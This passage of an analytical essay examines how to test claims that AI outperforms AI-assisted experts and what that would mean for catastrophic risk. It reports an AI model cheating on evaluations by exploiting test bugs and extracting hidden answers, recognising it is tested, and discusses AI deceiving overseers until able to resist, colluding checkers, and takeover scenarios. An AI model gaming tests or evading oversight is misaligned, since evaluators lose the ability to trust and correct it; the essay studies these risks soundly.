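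A cheaper test could keep only the one-click option and the system alone, and last a day instead of a week. The system produces a solution for $1,000. An expert then has eight hours and $200 of computing to improve it, at a total cost of $1,400. Separately, the system gets another $1,400 of computing to improve its original solution. With 194 programs and a different expert for each, this would cost about $740,000.

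If these were leading experts and their versions won clearly, the best-human version of the claim would be false for this system and this kind of work, and the general version would be in doubt. A win for the system would establish much less, because the experts might have won with a full week, more practice or time to look for weak points. It therefore takes much less work to show that the system can't beat assisted experts than to show that it can.

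Repeating the cheaper test with each new model would also show a trend. *Cyborg evals* suggests plotting what a model achieves alone as a percentage of what people achieve with it, and forecasting when the percentage will reach 100%. A rise from 60% to 90% over several models would be informative even if no single estimate were precise.

An even cheaper approach would help decide where to run such tests. For its article on automating the writer's job, Epoch AI spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three real tasks, mostly letting AI work alone. On one of them, writing a newsletter article, Claude Opus 4.5 received two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, and the writer would still have preferred to start again. The writer was judging a possible replacement, which may have biased the verdict, and the models are now old. But if people in many occupations tried this with current models, they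 could quickly find the fields where an expert with AI is still clearly better than AI alone. Testers could then spend their money on the fields where it is hard to tell.

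## How can a test be scored when people cannot check the answers?

The speed test needs no expert grader because a clock measures the result, but much intellectual work can't be scored this way. Suppose a system and a group of engineers assisted by AI each plan a city's water supply for the next 30 years, and the system puts a reservoir in a place that every engineer thinks is a mistake. Either the system is wrong or it has noticed something the engineers missed. If it outperforms every expert assisted by AI, nobody may be able to tell which.

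Some tasks don't have this problem, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051, but finding those two numbers from 8,051 takes longer. To check the water plan properly, however, the engineers would need most of the knowledge required to write a better one.

### Four ways to keep score

| What decides the score | Examples | Main weakness |
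|---|---|---|
| A machine | Formal proofs, running code | It checks only what somebody specified |
| Later events | Forecasts, laboratory experiments | The answer may take years and depend partly on luck |
| A direct contest | Games, markets | It compares the system only with the opponents it meets |
| People's judgment | Strategy, policy, running an organisation | The judges may be wrong or prefer the more persuasive answer |

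People can use machines, later events and contests to score a system that is better than any available expert. Nobody has to understand KataGo's moves to see that it won the game. Chemists can test a catalyst without knowing why an AI system proposed it.

Later events are less useful for scoring the water plan. The city would wait 30 years for the result, and it can build only one of the plans, so it would never find out how the other would have done.

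In his December definition, Altman named the jobs of president, chief executive and head of a very large laboratory. Those jobs consist largely of decisions like the water plan. The claim that AI outperforms people assisted by AI is therefore easiest to test in mathematics, programming, forecasting and games, where we learn the least about leadership.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Formal proofs can be scored most reliably. To use Lean, someone first writes the theorem as a precise formal statement. Every step of the proof must then follow from axioms, definitions or earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it, so people could quickly certify 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis.

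The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement means what mathematicians intended. In Lean, for example, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers (the counting numbers and zero), so someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks right but means something else. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case the kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion.

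People can usually catch such mistakes by reading the statement, which is much shorter than the proof. This works well for a famous problem that hundreds of experts have studied, but less well when a system has invented a new theory with hundreds of its own definitions.

The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem matters, so a system could prove many theorems that don't interest mathematicians. Testers can avoid both problems if, before the test starts, they choose the questions and have people write and check the formal statements. This would leave each side's ability to choose its own questions untested.

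### When the system cheats

Checks on running code have gaps too, and a capable system may look for them. METR (2026) had this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The model's estimated time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

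| How the attempts count | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far longer than any task in the test. When a model completes nearly all the short tasks, the estimate depends on a smaller number of long ones. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of those long tasks.

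When a model cheats on a task, the attempt can be counted as a failure, counted as a success, or left out, and none of these rules is clearly right. Counting it as a failure may underrate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Leaving it out can inflate the score if the model cheats most on the tasks it finds hardest. The best solution is to close the loophole and run the task again, although the model may then find another.

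METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions.

When a system competes against people assisted by AI, how testers score cheating could decide the winner. Suppose an expert notices that the system's solution exploits the test, and replaces it with honest work that solves only part of the task. This lowers her score if cheating counts as success, but may raise it if cheating counts as failure. Testers therefore need to choose the rule in advance and apply it to both sides, including experts who submit the system's exploit without noticing it.

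Two other problems can distort automatic scores. A system may have memorized a task's answer in training, which is one reason to use new tasks. It may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, but that observation doesn't show how much the reasoning changed its score.

### Sandwiching

For tasks that machines can't score, researchers have studied how well people can judge a model that knows more than they do. In 2021 Cotra proposed an experiment called *sandwiching*, so named because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts, who know less than the model about the task, and experts, who know more.

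The less knowledgeable group tries to get reliable answers from the model. They can question it however they like, but they can't consult the experts or anything experts have written. Once the group is satisfied, the experts check how well it did. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get good medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or the medical literature.

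Once AI is better than every expert, nobody will be able to judge its answers the way the experts in the experiment do. If a method of questioning the model works on many subjects where experts can check the results, that gives some reason to trust the method where they can't. The reason is weaker if the model's mistakes change as it improves.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind, in a simplified form that used existing answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of an Anthropic chatbot. Some questions came from specialized exams, and others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to read and ask the chatbot about.

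| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone, which is synergy. But the experiment was small, with five people on each task answering 100 questions with the model. The researchers also told participants the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Judges of a system that outperforms every expert would not get this feedback.

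Participants were also too confident. On the exam questions where their combined answers reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, they were right only 81% of the time. A judge like this is unreliable for the water plan, because the city could not tell which of her confident judgments were wrong.

Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who did much better than the others without AI. The person excluded from the exam-question group scored 84% alone, above the average for people using the model. Excluding these people made sense for sandwiching, which requires participants who know less than the model, but a test of OpenAI's claim would need to include them.

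### Judges who expect the AI to be right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, questioned what the synergy in Bowman and colleagues' experiment meant. They re-examined the data on exam questions and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't. Another possible explanation for the lower accuracy is that people talk to the model for longer when a question is hard.

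Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own with questions that few participants could answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's own answers were right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, talked to GPT-3.5 about them and then gave final answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the answer the model gave when asked directly. They fell short of the model because they ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong, but wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 it had got right.

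Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others on questions where the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not clearly higher.

The second experiment gave people better conditions. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online without other AI. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. The freelancers scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without, no better than GPT-4's 75%.

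After their research, the freelancers were on average more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Some received a $15 bonus for each correct answer, so lack of motivation does not fully explain the increase. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A wrong answer from GPT-4 may contain five true claims and one false one. Someone who looks up several of these claims will mostly find support, and could become more confident in the answer without being biased. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to see the AI's answer before or after doing their research.

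Another 10 people did the research without seeing the AI's answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and people weren't randomly assigned to it, so this is weak evidence that seeing the answers held good researchers back.

Graders could have the same problem even if nobody tells them which plan the system wrote. They might recognize its style, or guess what it would recommend, and score its plan higher because they assume its judgment is best. Graders who resent AI might score it lower.

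### Do people and AI judge better together?

A panel could also combine people's verdicts with an AI's. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Human-AI Complementarity*. People and an AI fact-checker judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, took its most common verdict, and measured its confidence by the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

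The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the majority vote of several people on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it did well on these same sentences, so that figure may be slightly too high, although many other cut-offs beat the AI alone.

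Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of AI help on sentences where the AI was unsure. People did best when they saw the AI's search results and quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. With this help, they were right more often where the AI was right (79%, up from 71%) and did no worse where it was wrong, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they made more mistakes where it was wrong.

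The evidence no longer helped people in a later round, when participants from the same pool had more practice and did better on their own. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Combining people's unassisted verdicts with the AI's still worked, with an accuracy of 90.3%.

Jain later worked on the studies by Xu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, which tried similar methods on a wider range of tasks and found little or no gain on average. Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions where it was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's, mainly because they accepted its correct suggestions. They did not clearly improve on questions the model got wrong.

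In Shi and colleagues' study, people without AI help correctly judged 90% of the detailed plans that contained unsafe actions. With the two kinds of AI help, this fell to 81% and 85%, though people judged more of the safe plans correctly. Other differences between the groups may partly explain these results.

One kind of help was a list of three possible answers in random order, each with a short explanation. When the model's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. They would have done better by picking at random. People didn't know which answer was the model's top one, so its explanation for the wrong answer was probably more convincing than its explanation for the right one.

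The safest way for a panel to grade the water plans is for each member to record a judgment first and then see evidence without an AI verdict. Shi and colleagues recommend testing both ideas, particularly on answers that the model gets wrong with high confidence. People would never see those answers under a method that sends them only the ones the AI is uncertain about.

### How to test the graders

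All these experiments depend on answers that the researchers already have, and such answers are hard to find. Shi and colleagues looked at more than 40 sets of questions and kept eight, and required at least 90% of the reference answers to be correct. Mistakes in an answer key written by experts can make a system that is better than the experts look worse than them. If 10% of the reference answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong, a perfect system would score 90%, while a system that copied the experts' mistakes would score 100%.

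Testers can measure how good their graders are before relying on them. They could give the panel pairs of plans in which one contains a serious error that they have planted, and count how often the panel prefers the sound plan. Call this share q. If the system's plan is truly better in a share p of comparisons, and the panel is equally reliable whichever side is better, the system will appear to win a share

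pq + (1−p)(1−q).

If p is 80% and q is 70%, the system appears to win only 62% of the time. By the formula for the speed test, detecting that lead takes about 134 comparisons instead of 20. If q is 50%, the panel is guessing and no number of comparisons will reveal the lead.

Random mistakes by the panel only make the system's lead look smaller, but a shared bias can make the system appear to lead when it doesn't. For example, a panel might be swayed by the number of figures in a plan, as people in Hackenburg and colleagues' debates seemed to be by the number of factual claims. Planted errors can reveal this bias only if they resemble the system's real mistakes, which may be unknown.

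For some leadership jobs, testers could use results instead of a panel. Suppose a system running companies would raise their annual profit growth by 3 percentage points, and growth varies across companies and years with a standard deviation of 30 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, testers would need about 1,570 company-years on each side, or 157 companies on each side for ten years. The system would be long out of date by then, and profit would still not measure everything a chief executive is responsible for.

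Some disagreements about the water plan are about preferences rather than facts. For example, residents may prefer an occasional shortage to higher bills. Jain and colleagues note that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. Even if a system could predict the residents' choice very well, recommending something else wouldn't show that it had outperformed them. Testers should therefore first ask the residents what they want, then score both plans by how well they achieve it.

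## What would it change about catastrophic risk?

An AI system trying to take control of society would face network defenders, regulators and rival companies that also have AI. If using AI lets them keep up with the system, its ability to outthink any unaided person is a poor guide to whether it could take control. Several writers have used versions of this argument to conclude that people are unlikely to lose control of AI.

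### People with AI against an AI with long-term plans

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), distinguish two kinds of AI. Short-term AI produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. Long-term AI pursues strategies that nobody can judge with confidence until they have played out. They accept that powerful long-term AI may exist but doubt that it would have a large advantage over people using short-term AI. They imagine a competition between two firms, one with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

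If AI without long-term goals is about as good as AI with them at engineering, hacking and science, both sides have equally good engineers, and strategy decides the contest. AI with long-term goals can therefore take over only if it is much stronger in several key fields. This test is easier for the AI to pass than OpenAI's definition, because the people it competes against can't use AI with long-term goals themselves.

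Barak and Edelman think extra intelligence helps least with strategy, because small unknowns grow until nobody can predict the outcome, as in weather forecasting. If the errors in a forecast double every month, information 1,000 times as precise extends the forecast by only about ten months.

Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance exams. The average doctor scored higher than about 88% of men, but the average chief executive of a company with at least 250 employees scored higher than only about 80%. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, since companies also choose executives for other qualities and none of these men was anywhere near superhuman. In the same data, executives of larger companies scored higher than those of smaller ones, so ability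 may matter more than Barak and Edelman suggest.

An AI might not need to see far ahead, either, because it could react faster than its rivals, try many plans at once and drop the ones that fail. One reader commented on the essay that AI needs to find only one long-term strategy with a significant advantage. Another pointed out that scientists and engineers make long-term plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, and nobody knew it would work until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. If great science requires such planning, people who use only short-term AI will have worse scientists.

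People also need to be able to trust their short-term AI. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accept a low score now and get high scores later. They think it wouldn't, because its training rewards each task separately. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with this, since the exploits helped the model with the task it was doing. But it shows that an assistant can mislead people without a long-term goal.

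### Superpowers depend on what everyone else has

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to take the form of many separate services, such as translation, engineering design and AI development. He called this *comprehensive AI services*. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligent agent with its own goals, the rest of the world could already have superintelligent help with planning and security.

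Bostrom described "superpowers", such as hacking and strategic planning, that might let an AI take over. Drexler points out that, by Bostrom's definition, a system has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. A system could therefore outperform every AI-assisted expert, as OpenAI's definition of superintelligence requires, and still have no superpowers.

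Suppose one company's system does k times as much useful work per chip as everyone else's AI and runs on a share s of the world's chips. It does more work than all the rest only if

k > (1 − s)/s.

A superintelligence with a tenth of the chips has to be more than nine times as productive per chip to outproduce those using the rest. But quantity doesn't always make up for quality. A thousand mediocre Go players voting on each move would probably lose to KataGo.

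The argument is also weaker if one developer gets far ahead. Drexler acknowledges that automating AI research could open a large gap between the leader and everyone else. The rest of the world would then defend itself with the equivalent of an older assistant.

Drexler thinks a world that prepared early could coexist with hostile superintelligent agents. Security teams would use advanced AI to simulate attacks and design defences with a wide safety margin. They would install these defences in advance, monitor who had the physical means to do serious harm and intervene where necessary. He admits this leaves many questions open, including how the world would reach that level of preparation. His proposal also assumes the defenders have time to prepare before anyone opposes them.

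Attack may still be easier than defence. A defender who stops 99% of attempts has only a 37% chance of stopping 100 in a row. If AI makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed but lets attackers make ten times as many attempts, the chance of stopping them all is still 37%. Several layers of defence would improve that chance, as would time to fix weaknesses between attempts.

Defenders do have some advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their Knight Institute essay that defenders can search their own systems for flaws before attackers find them, and that Google has used language models to do this for open-source software. This shows that AI helps defenders, but not that it helps them more than it helps attackers. Drexler notes that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of security. Like proofs in Lean, however, these proofs cover only what somebody has specified,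 and they can't stop an employee from revealing a password.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how unusual AI is, but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that slowing down defensive AI would be especially dangerous while adversaries are speeding up their attacks.

### Assistants with the same flaws

An AI system that defends people against another is much less useful if both have the same flaws. Drexler suggests making diverse AI systems compete and check one another's work, and thinks they could collude to deceive people only under peculiar and fragile conditions.

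But AI systems can fail together without colluding. If two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, only 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.60, as Shi and colleagues found for Sonnet and Gemini on a different set of tasks, 6.4% get past both. The second checker then catches about a third of what the first one misses, instead of nine-tenths.

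An assistant that shared a hostile system's aims would be worse, because it could perform well in every test and stay silent when it mattered. This possibility affects more than Drexler's proposal. The title of 80,000 Hours' 2026 interview with Cotra describes every AI company's safety plan as "use AI to make AI safe".

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "superintelligence" confuses the discussion. They focus on power, the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but far more powerful because of their knowledge and tools. They regard AI as another such tool, so they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people acting with its help. In effect, they predict that no system will meet the general version of OpenAI's claim.

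Narayanan and Kapoor think a capable AI can escape human control only if it gains enough power. People who worry about superintelligence often assume it will, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power. A bank, for example, could cap the payments an AI system can make, and the cap would apply no matter how clever the system's argument for a larger payment.

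They have less confidence in requiring a person to approve every action. This removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person ends up approving everything without really checking, or the firm loses business to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shutdowns and narrow permissions. If the system outperformed people assisted by AI, these measures would still be useful as long as it couldn't get around them.

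People may also be too slow to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few jobs require superhuman speed, and that people can automate the fast parts of those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, while keeping control of the whole. Drexler similarly expects AI to take over missile defence and financial trading while people continue to make strategic decisions. He notes that American nuclear strategy allows for an immediate response but took years to develop.

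This works best for emergencies that somebody has foreseen. After the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new rules for halting trading automatically. Societies can learn from a failure only if they survive it. Drexler expects small failures to come before large ones, which has usually been true of new technology but isn't guaranteed for AI.

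Drexler argues that leaders don't have to give up their authority over strategic decisions, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. But if a system meets the best-human version of the claim in strategy, a president who overrode its first choice would usually do worse than one who accepted it. A president could then keep the legal power to decide but have little reason to overrule the system.

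### Would companies keep people in charge?

A company has a commercial reason to keep people working with an AI as long as they improve its results by enough to cover their cost. Once they don't, the main remaining reasons to keep them are safety, law and customers' preferences.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour human control, because poorly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. Their example is self-driving cars: Waymo, which was cautious, did well, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. They acknowledge that competition between social media companies had worse results, partly because it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. They leave out military AI, although armies may have some of the strongest reasons to let AI act without waiting for a person.

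A simple calculation shows why a company might remove people even when society would be safer with them. Let p be the yearly chance of a disaster, r the fraction of disasters that human reviewers would prevent, L the company's loss from a disaster and c the reviewers' yearly cost. If safety is the only reason to keep them, the company saves money by doing so only when

prL > c.

Say p is 0.1%, r is 50% and c is $1 million. A disaster would do $10 billion of damage, but the company can lose no more than the $500 million it is worth. The reviewers prevent an expected $5 million of damage a year, but save the company only $250,000, so it is better off without them.

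Regulators can change this by requiring reviewers or making companies pay for more of the risk, for instance through compulsory insurance. Narayanan and Kapoor point to food, mining and aviation as industries where safety rules stopped companies from competing by cutting corners. They concede that rapid adoption of AI could leave regulators too little time to act.

Drexler sees little advantage in all-purpose AI agents when separate services could provide the same abilities. But some people would value an AI that they could tell to earn money with hardly any supervision.

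Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks people could gradually lose control even if every AI system did what its user wanted. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he describes a vicious cycle in which people voluntarily give AI more and more power until it controls the future and a growing share of resources. He has also criticized Altman for describing a future in which people have better tools while predicting that AI will soon be able to run OpenAI. If AI can do the chief executive's job, it isn't clear what a human chief executive using it would contribute.

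Mowshowitz thinks humanity would be unlikely to survive for long after losing control in this way. The pressure to hand over decisions is more plausible than that outcome. If AI did what its users wanted, governments could use it to enforce limits on AI's role, although each might fear falling behind the others.

### How many people would AI still need?

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) treats AI that can survive without people as a milestone to watch for, because an AI that killed everyone before then would also destroy itself. It could still kill everyone by mistake, or if it didn't care about its own survival.

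However, AI could take control without killing everyone. Cotra thinks it might take control while it still depends on people for important physical work, and then manipulate or coerce them into helping it become self-sufficient.

In her discussion with Lee, Cotra suggests counting how many people AI needs and tracking the number over time. She guesses that sustaining the world's AI systems now takes tens of millions of people. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a few people who had been coerced or had joined it willingly. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough even with far more automation. Machines might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone would still have to be there for the other 1%, and similar jobs exist all over the world.

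An AI's dependence on people protects those people only if they can refuse to cooperate. Tens of millions of workers might not know anything was wrong, or might not be able to afford to stop working.

### If a system outperformed assisted people

Human review would become a weaker safeguard if AI outperformed people assisted by AI in most fields. Reviewers who can't improve a system's decisions on average are probably missing many of its mistakes, or introducing as many as they correct.

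Human reviewers might still prevent disasters even if they make an AI's decisions less accurate overall. Suppose someone reviews 10,000 of an AI's decisions. She wrongly blocks 100 good ones, at a cost of $1,000 each, and stops one that would have cost $1 million. The AI would have made 99 more correct decisions without her, but she saves a net $900,000. A test that only counts correct decisions would make her look useless. But she would be less likely to catch the harmful decision if the AI were trying to hide it.

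Outperforming AI-assisted humans on a test wouldn't show that a system had hostile aims, access to money or machines, or the ability to carry out a plan in the real world. A system might prove theorems better than any mathematician assisted by AI but be able only to print its proofs. It could be dangerous if it persuaded someone to give it more access, but its skill in mathematics wouldn't show that it could persuade people.

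Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI would have to prove itself on minor decisions before anyone trusted it with important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws, its owner would shut it down. This scrutiny would catch a clumsy system, but not one that behaved well until it had enough power to resist. They consider such deception an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. That would be difficult if the detecting AI had the same flaws or aims.

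### If a system fell short

A system that can't outperform assisted people could still help cause a catastrophe. If people with AI are more capable than AI alone, that applies to criminals and terrorists too. Evidence of synergy is therefore a reason to worry less about AI taking over by itself and more about people misusing it. Barak and Edelman expect people to use AI for war and manipulation, though they set those risks aside in their essay.

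Many attacks require no superhuman skill. In Narayanan and Kapoor's example, criminals use AI to find a company's employees on social media and write each of them a convincing email. Neither task is harmful in itself, and AI can make the attack much cheaper without doing either one better than an expert.

AI could also cause enormous damage by accident. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that one misbehaving agent with control of almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. And a system that is weaker overall can still find a decisive flaw in a stronger one, as the program that beat KataGo did.

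### Which version of the claim does each risk need?

AI research affects the other risks because it could determine how far everyone else's assistants lag behind the most advanced AI. If one developer's AI improved much faster than its rivals', it might only need to outperform people assisted by older models to be a threat. AI research might speed up enough for this to happen even while human researchers were still useful.

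None of the four versions of the claim measures the danger from persuasion well. They compare an AI with other persuaders, but the people it tries to persuade may have AI advisers too. An AI that changes more minds than any assisted debater might still fail to manipulate an official whose assistant warns her. It might also succeed by finding one employee without such an assistant.

| Risk | Field | Version of the claim it needs | What else it needs |
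|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on poorly defended networks | Cyber defence | At most the older-assistant version | Someone, or an AI, with a reason to attack |
| AI overpowers well-defended countries | Cyber defence and strategy | At least the best-human version if defenders have equally good AI | Hostile aims, resources and a way to act |
| One developer gets far ahead | AI research | Possibly none; the same-system version if research continues without people | Enough computing, and rivals who can't catch up |
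| AI manipulates people in key positions | Persuasion | None of the four; AI has to persuade people who may have AI advisers | Contact with the right people |
| Companies and governments remove people from decisions | Strategy and management | Roughly the same-system version | Weak rules, or losses that fall on others |
| People misuse AI | Any field where AI helps them do harm | None | A person who wants to cause harm |
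| AI deliberately kills everyone and keeps running | Strategy and weapons, and eventually AI production | Possibly less than the general version | Hostile aims, a means of killing and self-sufficiency |
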